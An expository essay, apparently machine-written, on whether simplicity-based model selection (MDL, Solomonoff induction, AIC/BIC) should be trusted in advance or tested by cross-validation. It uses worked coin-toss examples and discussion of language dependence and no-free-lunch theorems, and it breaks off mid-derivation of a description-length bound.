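# Should simplicity-based model selection be trusted in advance or tested against data?

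## Choosing between simple and complex models: the basic ideas

Model selection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how to choose between explanations of different complexity for the same limited data. The explanations are usually grouped into model classes, which are sets of candidate hypotheses of one form, such as all straight lines or all cubic curves. A single hypothesis is a member of a class with every number filled in, such as y = 2x + 1. Many selection methods apply Occam's razor, the maxim against assuming more than one needs, by calculating how briefly each class can describe the data and preferring the class with the shortest description.

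Curve fitting shows why a preference for simpler models is attractive. Suppose a researcher has measured twenty points that scatter around a smooth curve. A straight line may miss the bend in the points, which is called underfitting. A polynomial of degree nineteen can pass exactly through all twenty points, noise included, and then miss the twenty-first by a wide margin, which is called overfitting. According to Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, experiments on real data from many fields show that a high-degree polynomial fitted to a small sample matches that sample very well but usually does badly on a second sample from the same source. The researcher can't detect this problem from the error on the first sample, because that error can only fall as the degree goes up.

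So every practical method trades fit against complexity. People disagree about what justifies a particular trade-off. Some hold that theory justifies preferring the simpler model before anyone has tested that preference against data. Others regard the preference as a rule of thumb that deserves trust only where the models it selects have predicted unseen data well. The example of a coin shows how the two views differ.

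Suppose a coin is tossed 100 times and lands heads 60 times. One model class contains only the fair coin. The other contains every possible coin, with a probability of heads θ anywhere from 0 to 1. For a given θ, the probability of the exact sequence of tosses is θ⁶⁰(1 − θ)⁴⁰, which is greatest at θ = 0.6, the value for the fitted coin. The larger class includes θ = 0.5, so its best-fitting coin never fits worse than the fair coin. Choosing by fit alone would therefore favour the larger class unless exactly half the tosses are heads, in which case the two classes tie.

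### Code lengths and probabilities

To weigh fit against complexity one needs a common unit, and the methods at issue here use bits. A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each possible data set, in such a way that no string is the beginning of another, so that a receiver can tell where each one ends. Short strings are scarce. At most two data sets can have a description one bit long, and at most four can have one of two bits. Probability is scarce in the same way, since at most two outcomes can have a probability of one half or more, and at most four can have a quarter or more. Kraft's inequality makes the parallel exact: the lengths L(x) of any such code satisfy Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1. It follows that every probability distribution P yields a code with lengths

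L(x) = −log₂ P(x),

up to rounding, and that every code yields a distribution. An outcome with probability 1/8 gets 3 bits.

The code length −log₂ P(x) is also what forecasters call the log loss, the penalty for having given probability P(x) to what then happened. A distribution that gives the data a shorter code therefore also predicts them better by this measure. As Grünwald stresses, using a code does not require believing that the matching distribution generated the data, though if it did, no other code would be shorter on average.

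Under the fair coin each toss costs exactly 1 bit, and the sequence costs 100. Under the fitted coin a head costs −log₂ 0.6 = 0.737 bits and a tail −log₂ 0.4 = 1.322 bits, so the sequence costs

60 × 0.737 + 40 × 1.322 = 44.2 + 52.9 = 97.1 bits.

That saves 2.9 bits, but a receiver could not decode the message without knowing that θ is 0.6, so the message length must also include the bits needed to specify θ.

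### The two-part code

The oldest way to penalize complexity is the two-part code, which describes a hypothesis H and then uses it to describe the data D. The total length, L(H) + L(D | H), is called the description length. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present this as a transmission in which Alice sends Bob a parameter value, then sends the data in the code defined by that value. She chooses the value that minimizes the total length. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, introduced by the information theorist Jorma Rissanen in 1978, is to choose the model or model class with the shortest description length.

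How many bits does θ need? The number of heads in 100 tosses can be anything from 0 to 100, and naming it exactly takes log₂ 101, about 6.7 bits. This is more precision than pays for itself. Ten values of θ spaced one tenth apart need only log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, and even if 0.6 falls halfway between two of them, the rounding lengthens the coded tosses by less than one bit. In general the best spacing shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, and each parameter then costs about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant that does not depend on n. For n = 100 the main term is ½ log₂ 100 = 3.3 bits. The bill for the coin of unknown bias is

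97.1 + 3.3 = 100.4 bits,

against 100 for the fair coin, which has no parameter to state. (Saying which of the two classes is in use takes one further bit on either side, and cancels.) The two-part code selects the fair coin.

The fair coin wins by 0.4 bits, and one more head would have reversed the result, since the fitted coin's total with 61 heads is 99.8 bits. With a margin this small, the constant term in the code length matters. Refined MDL replaces the two-part code with a single code that minimizes the worst-case excess length. For the fitted coin, this adds ½ log₂(π/2), or 0.33 bits, which widens the fair coin's lead to about 0.7 bits. Grünwald's tutorial gives −2.67 instead of +0.33, which would make the fitted coin win. The error is in the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine θ. For a coin it is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), but the tutorial uses the reciprocal.

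All of these codes are tailored to coins, but Kolmogorov complexity is not. It is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed general-purpose language, that prints the data and then halts. A string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 has a very short program. A string from 10,000 tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, since fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Switching to another general-purpose language changes the complexity of any data set by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data set is. That change hardly matters for long data sets, but on 100 tosses it could easily be much larger than a difference of 0.4 bits. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every data set, so in practice people use narrower codes like the ones above.

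### Averaging over the parameter

A two-part code is a little wasteful, because it sets aside a description of the same tosses under every value of θ when one would do. The Bayesian alternative names no value at all. It starts from a prior, a distribution w(θ) over the parameter, and averages:

P(D | class) = ∫ P(D | θ) w(θ) dθ.

The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model class assigns to the data, averaged over its models according to a prior. Its negative logarithm is the length of a code that is never longer than a two-part code built on the same prior. The marginal likelihood also penalizes complexity, though its formula has no separate penalty term, because a class that spreads its probability over many possible data sets has less to assign to the one that occurred.

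With a uniform prior, the marginal likelihood of the 100 tosses is 1 divided by 101 times the number of ways of placing 60 heads among 100 tosses, which gives a code length of 100.1 bits. The fair coin wins again, but at odds of about 1.1 to 1, which is close to no evidence either way. Most of the uniform prior sits on biases such as 0.1 or 0.9, which the tosses rule out. If the statistician instead expects a mild bias at most and spreads the prior evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the code length for the same tosses falls to about 98.8 bits, and the coin of unknown bias wins by more than a bit.

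### The Akaike and Bayesian criteria

Integrals of this kind are often hard to compute, and much applied work relies on two formulas that need only the best fit and a count of parameters. In the notation of *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression (the automatic search for equations that fit data), they are

AIC = −2ℓ + 2d and BIC = −2ℓ + d ln N,

where ℓ is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting member gives to the data, d is the number of adjustable parameters, and N is the number of observations. The lower score wins. AIC is the Akaike information criterion, BIC the Bayesian information criterion. Halving both and converting to bits makes them comparable with the figures for the coin: AIC adds 1.44 bits for each parameter, BIC adds ½ log₂ N.

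BIC's penalty is thus the main term of the two-part code. In 1978, Rissanen derived the formula through coding and Gideon Schwarz derived it through a Bayesian approximation; *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives both derivations. The coin of unknown bias scores 100.4 bits under BIC, which selects the fair coin, and 97.1 + 1.4 = 98.5 bits under AIC, which selects the coin of unknown bias. The gap between the penalties grows with the amount of data, and its effect depends on whether the true process is among the candidates.

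AIC and BIC penalise every parameter equally, although some parameters add more flexibility than others. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt (2000) on two laws of perceived intensity from psychophysics. Stevens' law has the form y = ax^b and Fechner's the form y = a ln(x + b), each with two parameters and added noise. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of them because it can fit more patterns, a difference that counting parameters does not capture. AIC and BIC would have chosen the wrong law in the same samples, since their penalties cancel when the numbers of parameters are equal. Refined MDL measures this flexibility directly and corrects for it.

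### Testing on data left out

One can compare models by how well they predict data that were set aside, instead of computing a penalty for complexity. A method looks better than it is when it is trained and evaluated on the same data, an observation that *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) traces to Larson in 1931. The simplest remedy is hold-out testing, which fits each model on one part of the data and scores it on the rest.

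Testing on a single split of the data can mislead. Suppose 30 of the 60 heads came in the first fifty tosses and 30 in the last fifty. A coin fitted to the first half has θ = 0.6 and predicts the second half with a log loss of 48.5 bits, against 50 for the fair coin. If the halves had instead contained 35 and 25 heads, the fitted value would have been 0.7 and the log loss on the second half 56.3 bits, so the test would have favored the fair coin even though the total number of heads was the same.

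Cross-validation reduces this dependence on luck by repeating the exercise over different splits and averaging the scores. In V-fold cross-validation one divides the data into V blocks and leaves out each block in turn. Leave-one-out cross-validation carries this to the limit, with a single observation in each block. For the coin it can be done by hand. Leaving out a head leaves 59 heads among 99 tosses, so the refitted coin gives the missing head a probability of 59/99 = 0.596, at a cost of 0.747 bits. Leaving out a tail leaves 39 tails among 99, a probability of 0.394 and a cost of 1.344 bits. The total is

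60 × 0.747 + 40 × 1.344 = 44.8 + 53.8 = 98.6 bits.

The fair coin has nothing to refit and still costs 100. Leave-one-out selects the coin of unknown bias, by 1.4 bits.

| Method | Fair coin (bits) | Coin of unknown bias (bits) | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit, no penalty | 100 | 97.1 | unknown bias |
| AIC | 100 | 98.5 | unknown bias |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 100 | 98.6 | unknown bias |
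| Marginal likelihood, uniform prior | 100 | 100.1 | fair coin |
| Two-part code, or BIC | 100 | 100.4 | fair coin |

### Why the verdicts differ

The fit is 97.1 bits under every method, but the penalty for one parameter varies. In leave-one-out, the penalty is the extra bits needed to predict each toss from the other 99 instead of from all 100, about 1.5 bits in total. This is close to AIC's 1.44 bits because the two methods are equivalent for large samples under suitable conditions, as Stone proved in a paper that *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) cites. The two-part code needs 3.3 bits to convey θ to a receiver who has seen no tosses. Leave-one-out never includes the bits needed to learn θ from nothing, because it predicts every toss from 99 others. Predicting each toss only from those before it does include them.

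The two penalties suit different purposes. Arlot and Celisse class AIC and leave-one-out among the procedures that estimate prediction error, and BIC and most MDL methods among those that aim to identify the true model. On 100 tosses, leave-one-out rejects the fair-coin model when either side comes up at least 58 times, and the two-part code rejects it when either side comes up at least 61 times, so they disagree only at 58, 59 and 60. When the coin really is fair, leave-one-out wrongly rejects it in about 13% of such runs and the two-part code in about 3.5%.

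The two-part code raises fewer false alarms than leave-one-out but misses more real biases, so it is not necessarily the more careful method. Both mistakes do about the same harm. Predicting with θ = 0.6 when the coin is fair wastes about 0.029 bits on every future toss, and predicting with θ = 0.5 when the bias is 0.6 wastes about the same. The choice therefore depends on how common fair coins are among the coins one is likely to meet. The two-part code makes an assumption about this by reserving half its probability for θ = 0.5 and spreading the other half over all other values, while leave-one-out gives 0.5 no special weight. We cannot tell from the 60 heads which treatment is right.

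### No free lunch

Theorems from the 1990s, due mainly to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer, show that some such dependence is unavoidable. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tried six kinds, found none tasty, and must predict whether the other two are tasty.

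The two unseen bowls can be labelled in four ways: both tasty, only the first tasty, only the second tasty, or neither tasty. A learner that favours the simplest rule predicts that neither is tasty. It gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and none right in one case, an average of 50%. A contrarian learner that predicts two tasty bowls also averages 50%. So does every other learner, whatever the labels of the first six bowls, because any pair of guesses is fully right in one case, half right in two, and fully wrong in one. Choosing between learners by cross-validation on the six known bowls doesn't change this average, because the chosen learner still makes one of the same four pairs of guesses. On this average, cross-validation does no better than anti-cross-validation, which picks the learner with the worst score on the data left out.

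The average gives every labelling equal weight, which is a strong assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because however many bowls one has tried, the odds for the next are still even. Similarly, giving equal weight to every sequence of 100 coin tosses is exactly the fair-coin hypothesis, under which 60 heads carry no information about the next toss. Wolpert argued that anyone who believes the world is more favourable to learning than this must justify that belief. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply, convincingly, that he must justify the equal weights. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the theorem's practical relevance likewise depends on how real learning problems are distributed, and *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) attributes success on unseen cases to how well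 a learner is "aligned" with the world.

Without the equal weights, a weaker result still holds. Any rule that maps data alone to predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Every such rule therefore has an inductive bias, meaning that it favours one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. This applies to testing as much as to simplicity, so it is not a reason to prefer testing. A two-part code depends on the choice of code for the hypotheses, and a marginal likelihood depends on the prior. Cross-validation depends on the list of candidates and on the assumption that the data left out resemble the data to come. The 98.6 bits are likewise no guide to toss 101 if somebody swaps the coin after toss 100.

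## The universal prior: simplicity as a starting assumption about the world

If every learner has an inductive bias, we can look for the least restrictive one. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed considering every hypothesis that a computer program can express and giving shorter programs more weight. His 1964 paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the prior probability of a string of symbols on the lengths of the inputs that make a general-purpose computer print it. Solomonoff admitted that he had few rigorous results, and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the idea mathematically rigorous around 1970.

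Some defenders of Solomonoff induction, as people now call it, make ambitious claims about the problem of induction, the question of what entitles anyone to draw conclusions about unseen cases from seen ones. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote a leading textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, write that it "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem. Sterkenburg (2026) quotes this passage in *Solomonoff Induction* in order to dispute it. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011), one can now argue that "the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved".

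### A mixture of every computable hypothesis

The data are a string of bits that arrive one at a time, and the task is to give a probability to the next bit. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that this covers both forecasting and classification, because one can encode weather records, share prices or labelled photographs as bits and then predict how the string continues. A hypothesis ν is a program that gives each bit a probability based on the bits before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives ν(x), the probability of a whole string x.

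Each hypothesis starts with the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. A hypothesis that takes 10 bits starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits with about one in a billion. Kraft's inequality ensures that the weights add up to no more than 1. The preference for short programs is Occam's. Rathmanner and Hutter credit the refusal to give any hypothesis a weight of zero to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that is consistent with the observations. The universal prior then averages over all the hypotheses:

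ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x).

As the bits come in, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave them high probability.

One can derive almost the same prior without mentioning simplicity. Suppose that some program of at most ℓ bits governs the world, and give equal probability to all 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits. If a program needs only k bits, the remaining ℓ−k bits can be anything, so 2^(ℓ−k) of the strings run that program. Its probability is therefore 2^(ℓ−k)/2^ℓ = 2^(−k). Short programs get more weight because more strings begin with them. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor". The derivation presupposes a language that determines which program each string runs, and a different language would give the programs different probabilities.

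### The regret bound

The main theorem in favour of the universal prior concerns regret, the extra log loss that one predictor accumulates compared with another on the same data. It holds for every hypothesis ν in the mixture and every string x, and the proof takes three lines:

1. ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x), because the sum ξ(x) includes the term w(ν) ν(x) and has no negative terms.
2. −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) − log₂ w(ν), by taking logarithms and changing signs.
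3. Regret = −log₂ ξ(x) − (−log₂ ν(x)) ≤ −log₂ w(ν).

With the weights above, the bound is K(ν) bits. If the best weather model is a 1,000-bit program, the universal prior loses at most 1,000 bits more than that model in total, however long the record grows. Over a million predictions, that averages at most a thousandth of a bit each.

The theorem assumes nothing about where the data come from, so it holds even if an adversary chooses every bit. If a computable process generates the data, a further theorem guarantees that the predictions converge, with probability 1, to that process's probabilities. None of this contradicts the no-free-lunch theorem. The universal prior will do badly on a string of fair coin tosses, as will every other method, but the bound ensures that it won't fall far behind any computable method.

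### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem is the formal version of the fixed limit, mentioned earlier, on how far a change of language can alter program lengths. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for A written in language B. Putting this interpreter in front of any A-program gives a B-program with the same output, so K_B(x) is at most K_A(x) plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping A and B gives the bound in the other direction. The same reasoning applies to hypotheses. Together with the regret bound, it provides a strong defence of the universal prior as a predictor, because choosing the less suitable language adds at most c bits to that bound over the whole future.

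### Simplicity and laws of nature

People want a theory to make predictions, but they also want to know which laws hold, and data may not be enough to determine that, even in principle. In *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, the philosopher Chen (2022) gives an example from electrodynamics. In the usual theory, the world contains charged particles and an electromagnetic field, and a few short equations govern both. In a rival theory, the field does not exist, and one enormous extra law lists the values that the usual theory assigns to it at every point and time. The particles move identically in both theories, so every observation anyone will make fits both. Hardly anyone would take the rival seriously, and Chen thinks this is reasonable because its laws are much more complicated.

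Chen's principle of nomic simplicity ("nomic" means having to do with laws) is that, other things being equal, "simpler propositions are more likely to be laws". A rule that simpler propositions are more likely to be *true* would break the axioms of probability. Every straight line is also a cubic curve whose higher coefficients are zero, so the statement that some line fits the world can't be more probable than the statement that some cubic does. Chen's principle avoids this problem because a proposition can be true without being a law. The universal prior also avoids it if we read its weights as attached to claims of the form "this program generates the data", which exclude one another.

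Chen describes the principle as a "rock-bottom" one that people should adopt before they investigate, and *Laws of Physics* (2023) likewise presents it as one that "is not justified by anything else". Chen argues for it indirectly. Science needs induction, which Hume showed cannot be justified without circularity, so inquiry has to start from some assumption. This one also accounts for judgments that physicists already make in cases like the missing field. Chen notes that criteria such as AIC cannot replace the principle because they compare theories that predict different things.

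No test could bear on this principle, so accepting it is purely a matter of trust in advance. The principle is also only as well supported as the judgments it systematises. It gives someone who has no opinion about which of the two theories is correct no reason to form one, and Chen accepts that a person can consistently give up the claim to know the laws. The principle also doesn't support the specific weights 2^(−K), because Chen treats simplicity as a vague notion with many aspects, on which people agree in clear cases, rather than as a number of bits.

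### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable predictor can achieve this regret bound, by an argument that goes back to one the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor p, we can build an infinite binary sequence by choosing each bit to be a value to which p, given the earlier bits, assigns probability at most one half. The sequence is itself computable, since a program can generate it by running p and applying this short rule. The log loss of p is at least 1 bit at every step, while the program that generates the sequence has no loss. After n steps the regret of p is therefore at least n bits, so no constant bounds it.

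A coin of unknown bias θ provides a simple example. With a uniform prior over θ, the predicted probability of heads after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The diagonal sequence always takes the outcome the predictor considers less likely, with tails for ties. The probability of heads is 1/2 before the first toss, so the first outcome is tails. The probability then falls to 1/3, so the second is heads. It returns to 1/2, so the third is tails, then falls to 2/5, so the fourth is heads. The sequence alternates in this way forever. The predictor never learns this simple pattern because its model class contains only coins whose tosses are independent. The alternating pattern can be added to the class, but the enlarged predictor has a diagonal sequence of its own.

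It follows that no computer can run the universal prior. If one could, the universal prior's diagonal sequence would be computable, the program for that sequence would be among the hypotheses in the mixture, and the regret could not grow without limit. Sterkenburg points out that the claim of optimality is attractive because it compares the universal prior with every method that anyone could use, but that the universal prior is not itself one of those methods.

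Levin's version of the theory partly avoids the obstacle. It widens the class of hypotheses to those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, without showing how close the estimates are. The mixture over this wider class belongs to the class. Its predictions, however, are ratios of two such probabilities, which are harder to approximate. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Anybody who issues a forecast must stop at some estimate. Sterkenburg observes that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies.

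### Two languages and 200 bits

Suppose a string begins with ten zeros. One hypothesis is that the zeros continue forever, and another is that the string switches to ones after the tenth place. In a familiar language such as Python, the first hypothesis has the shorter program. In a language whose basic commands include "ten zeros, then ones", the second may be shorter. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) calls the first kind of language "natural" and the second "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Both kinds can express every computable hypothesis, and the mathematics of the universal prior does not favour either.

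Numbers show how much hangs on the choice. Let A and B be two languages with translators of 200 bits in each direction, which is only 25 characters of ordinary text. The length of a hypothesis can then differ by up to 200 bits between A and B, and its prior weight by a factor of up to 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60. Here is a case in which only one of two hypotheses changes length:

| | Language A | Language B |
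|---|---|---|
| Length of hypothesis H₁ | 100 bits | 300 bits |
| Length of hypothesis H₂ | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Prior odds | 2^100 to 1 for H₁ | 2^100 to 1 for H₂ |

The odds have shifted by a factor of 2^200, from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other. If H₂ had also changed by 200 bits in the opposite direction, the factor would have been 2^400. One bit of evidence is one bit of difference in log loss, and it doubles the odds. Someone who starts with B therefore needs 200 bits of evidence to reach the odds that A gives at the outset.

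How much data that takes depends on the hypotheses. If H₁ correctly predicts every bit with certainty and H₂ treats each bit as a fair coin toss, 200 observations are enough. If one hypothesis is a fair coin and the other is a coin with θ = 0.6, each toss supplies about 0.029 bits of evidence on average, so about 6,900 tosses are needed. If the hypotheses give the same probability to everything observable, no amount of data will change the odds, and the choice of language permanently determines which hypothesis is favored.

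Two languages can also differ by far more than 200 bits. Muhlstein (2020) proves in *The Relativity of Induction* that, for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses consistent with them, a language can be found that puts those hypotheses in any chosen order. Sterkenburg traces the disagreement over invariance to whether the languages or the data are fixed first. If two languages are fixed first, the difference per observation shrinks towards zero as data are collected, but if the languages are picked after the data are fixed, as they would be by a researcher with a finished data set, the difference can be any size.

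Muhlstein also argues that no language is the simplest. Each language looks simplest when length is measured in it, because every other language then needs an interpreter, which adds length. So length can't determine which language to measure it in, though people may have some other reason to prefer one.

### Does simplicity do the work?

The proof of the regret bound relies on dominance, the property that ξ(x) is never less than w(ν) ν(x). It does not depend on how the weights relate to program length. If the two hypotheses of 10 and 30 bits exchange weights, the theorem still holds, with a bound of 30 bits for the 10-bit hypothesis and 10 bits for the 30-bit one. The predictions also still converge. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* describes dominance as "the central ingredient in the convergence proof" and extends the result to arbitrary weights.

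Sterkenburg concludes from this that the theory does not support Occam's razor in the way its defenders suppose. The universal prior is provably reliable because it gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight. Feeding the machine a biased stream of bits instead of fair coin tosses produces the same family of priors, but removes the link between a program's probability and its length.

The objection is sound, but simplicity keeps two smaller roles. Positive weights on infinitely many hypotheses can add up to 1 only if all but finitely many of them are tiny, so every such prior must in the end give little weight to very long programs. This does not help to choose between hypotheses of 100 and 200 bits. The other role is more useful. For any computable weighting v, one can describe a hypothesis by first describing v and then using the code that v defines, which gives

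K(ν) ≤ −log₂ v(ν) + K(v) + a constant.

The simplicity weights therefore never give a much worse bound than another weighting, unless that weighting takes a long description. Rathmanner and Hutter likewise say that any other reasonable prior has about the same bounds or weaker ones. This makes simplicity a sensible hedge for somebody who does not know which weights to use. The bound is not evidence that the world is simple, and the constant and K(v) depend on the language.

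### Neth's dilemma

The two main difficulties with the universal prior are that it depends on the choice of language and that it can't be computed. Defenders' standard reply to the first is that universal priors based on different languages dominate each other, so they agree on which events have probability zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that when priors agree in this way, their predictions converge with probability 1 as shared data accumulate. The standard reply to the second is that one can approximate the prior, for instance by searching for short programs and stopping after a fixed time. Solomonoff regarded the uncomputable original as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems".

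Neth argues that the two replies are incompatible. Any approximation that people can use is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. A second approximation may give that sequence positive probability. The two then differ on which events have probability zero, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. For example, a predictor that treats the data as fair coin flips can have a diagonal sequence consisting entirely of zeros. However many zeros arrive, it gives the next one a probability of one half. Another computable predictor gives the all-zero sequence probability 1, and the two never converge as they see the same zeros. Neth also cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one predictor gives positive probability to an event and another gives it probability zero, the first must also give positive probability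 to the two approaching maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

Requiring all acceptable approximations to agree about what is impossible would make them jointly exclude some computable patterns in advance, and the universal prior was meant to exclude none. Another option is to treat the approximations only as ways of reporting a prior that is itself uncomputable. Neth doubts that any physical agent can have such a prior, because an agent's behaviour can reflect only what the agent can compute.

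The dilemma removes a guarantee, but two carefully built approximations may still agree on ordinary data, and a computable mixture keeps its regret bound against each predictor it includes. The dilemma most weakens the advice to approximate the ideal. Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and finite limits, so the advice alone rules out no computable method.

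### Natural machines and existing information

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) calls dependence on a particular language the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory. Rathmanner and Hutter address this by considering only natural reference machines, which have no built-in bias towards strings that look complicated. A programmer can invent a language in which "print j" produces some long and intricate text, but once a compiler turns this into the machine's basic instructions, the text has to appear in full and the program is no longer short. More formally, they assume that a short interpreter always exists between any two natural systems.

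This rules out deliberate cheating. But the test needs a numerical threshold for "short" and an agreed machine to start from, and Rathmanner and Hutter concede that they have neither. They call picking the most natural machine "a circular endeavor". A gap of 200 bits might well pass as short, though it is enough to reverse the result in the table above. And if people recognise a natural machine from experience of which concepts have proved useful, they are not trusting the resulting prior wholly in advance of the data.

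*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) accepts that last point and replaces absolute simplicity with a measure of how accessible a hypothesis is from an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is very long when written out in full, shorter as a compressed file for a reader who can open it, shorter still as a web address for a reader who is online, and three words long for someone who knows the play by heart. Formally, the machine can read a store of existing information q while it runs, and the prior gives more weight to programs that are short given q. If q contains an interpreter for a more suitable language, a program only has to include the interpreter's address. An address among a million items takes about 20 bits, so using a 200-bit interpreter that is already in the store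 adds only about a tenth of the interpreter's length to the program.

Write M^q for this relative universal prior, p for the complete code of a rival predictor, and L for log loss. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that on any data x

L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)] + a constant,

where M^(p,q) is the same prior with p added to the store. The logarithm is the number of bits that access to p would save somebody who already has q and wants to describe the data. A rival can therefore win by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks, as it would if someone had copied in next year's football results. A second theorem shows that no short program can create such information out of nothing. Random material in the rival's code does no harm to the bound, even if there is an infinite amount of it, because it saves no bits on x.

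In the same paper, Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a track record alone can't justify a bias. Inferring that a bias will work on the next problem because it worked on past ones is itself learning from examples, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to that inference too. In their view, some bias must come before all the evidence, and accessibility is the only one they find defensible. The argument shows that testing alone is not enough, but it gives a statistician with two candidate priors and plenty of data no reason to ignore which has predicted better.

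This is the best reply to the problem of language dependence because it replaces an arbitrary choice with a fact about the learner's situation. However, the prior now varies from one learner to another, and much of its justification comes from experience, since the contents of the store came largely from earlier observation. The arrangement of the store matters too, since an item with a short address counts as simpler than the same item with a long one. M^q remains uncomputable, and Ebtekar and colleagues do not analyze the trade-off between computing time and data. They say the guarantee is comparative, meaning that M^q may predict badly, but then no realistic alternative will predict much better.

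That guarantee, like the original regret bound, is about log loss. Two hypotheses that assign the same probabilities to all the data have the same log loss, whichever of them is true. The relative prior still ranks them by how easily the learner can reach each one from what is already in the store, but the theorem gives no reason to believe the ranking.

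## Simplicity as a strategy with guarantees

Someone can prefer simple models without believing that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Webb asked what good simple models are in a complex world, Grünwald replied that MDL is a strategy of choosing simple models while the sample is small. A strategy makes no claim about the world, so it can be "clever" or "stupid" but not true or false. A proof that this strategy is clever whatever the world is like would be a reason to trust it in advance, without relying on the universal prior.

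### Simple models for small samples

In Grünwald's example, a quantity y follows the curve exp(x), plus random noise, for x between −1 and 1. No polynomial equals exp(x), so if the candidates are polynomials, all of them are false. MDL still works well. It selects a low degree when there are few points and a higher one as points accumulate, and the selected curve gets arbitrarily close to exp(x). The low degree loses little accuracy at the start, because some quadratic stays within 0.05 of exp(x) over the whole interval. If noise typically shifts each point by 0.5, twenty points are too few to detect so small a discrepancy. Some polynomial of degree nineteen is far closer to exp(x), but fitting twenty noisy points won't find it.

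Another advantage of a fitted quadratic is that its error on the sample is close to its error on new points, because quadratics can match only a few of the patterns that twenty noisy points might form. If quadratics are too simple, the researcher sees a large error and knows to try something else. A degree-nineteen polynomial fits the sample perfectly, so the researcher gets no such warning. Grünwald adds that this contrast can be proved only under further conditions, including that one of the candidates generates the data.

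Critics also call MDL arbitrary, because changing the code changes which models have short descriptions. Grünwald replies that refined MDL prescribes the code when one compares a finite number of well-behaved classes, and that relabelling the parameters does not alter the result. In other cases, the statistician still has some choice. For example, a statistician modelling sequences of 0s and 1s in which each symbol depends on the one before might want a simpler class inside this one. That class could consist of independent tosses of a biased coin, or of sequences in which each symbol repeats its predecessor with some fixed probability. Both have one parameter, and MDL does not determine which to use. Grünwald considers this unavoidable, because someone must also divide the hypotheses into classes when using AIC or cross-validation, and treating all hypotheses alike leads to extreme overfitting.

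Grünwald's formal reason for calling the strategy clever is that MDL's prediction error typically converges to the lowest attainable as data accumulate, while choosing by fit alone often fails to converge when the set of candidates is rich enough. But convergence alone is a weak recommendation, because a strategy for small samples needs a guarantee that holds for small samples. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization*, cites a learner that memorizes every example and answers "no" to every case it has not met. If the possible cases can be listed one by one, this learner converges too, because it eventually meets nearly every case that is likely to come up.

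### The description-length bound

Such a guarantee exists for classification. Suppose a biologist has m photographs from an underwater camera, each labelled as showing a sea bass or not, and wants a rule for labelling new ones. A rule's training error is the share of the m photographs it mislabels, and its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new one. The biologist assumes only that all the photographs, old and new, are drawn independently from the same source.

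The derivation has four steps.

1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value. For a single rule h, chosen before seeing the data, the training error and the true error differ by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²).
2. Choose a code that describes each rule h in b(h) bits. Let d be the total risk of failure that is acceptable, and give rule h the share d × 2^(−b(h)).
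3. Set 2 exp(−2mε²) equal to that share and solve for ε. The result is a separate margin for each rule, √[(b(h) ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / 2m].
4. The probability that at least one rule exceeds its margin is no more than the sum of the shares. By Kraft's inequality, that sum is at most d.

So with probability at least 1 − d, every rule satisfies

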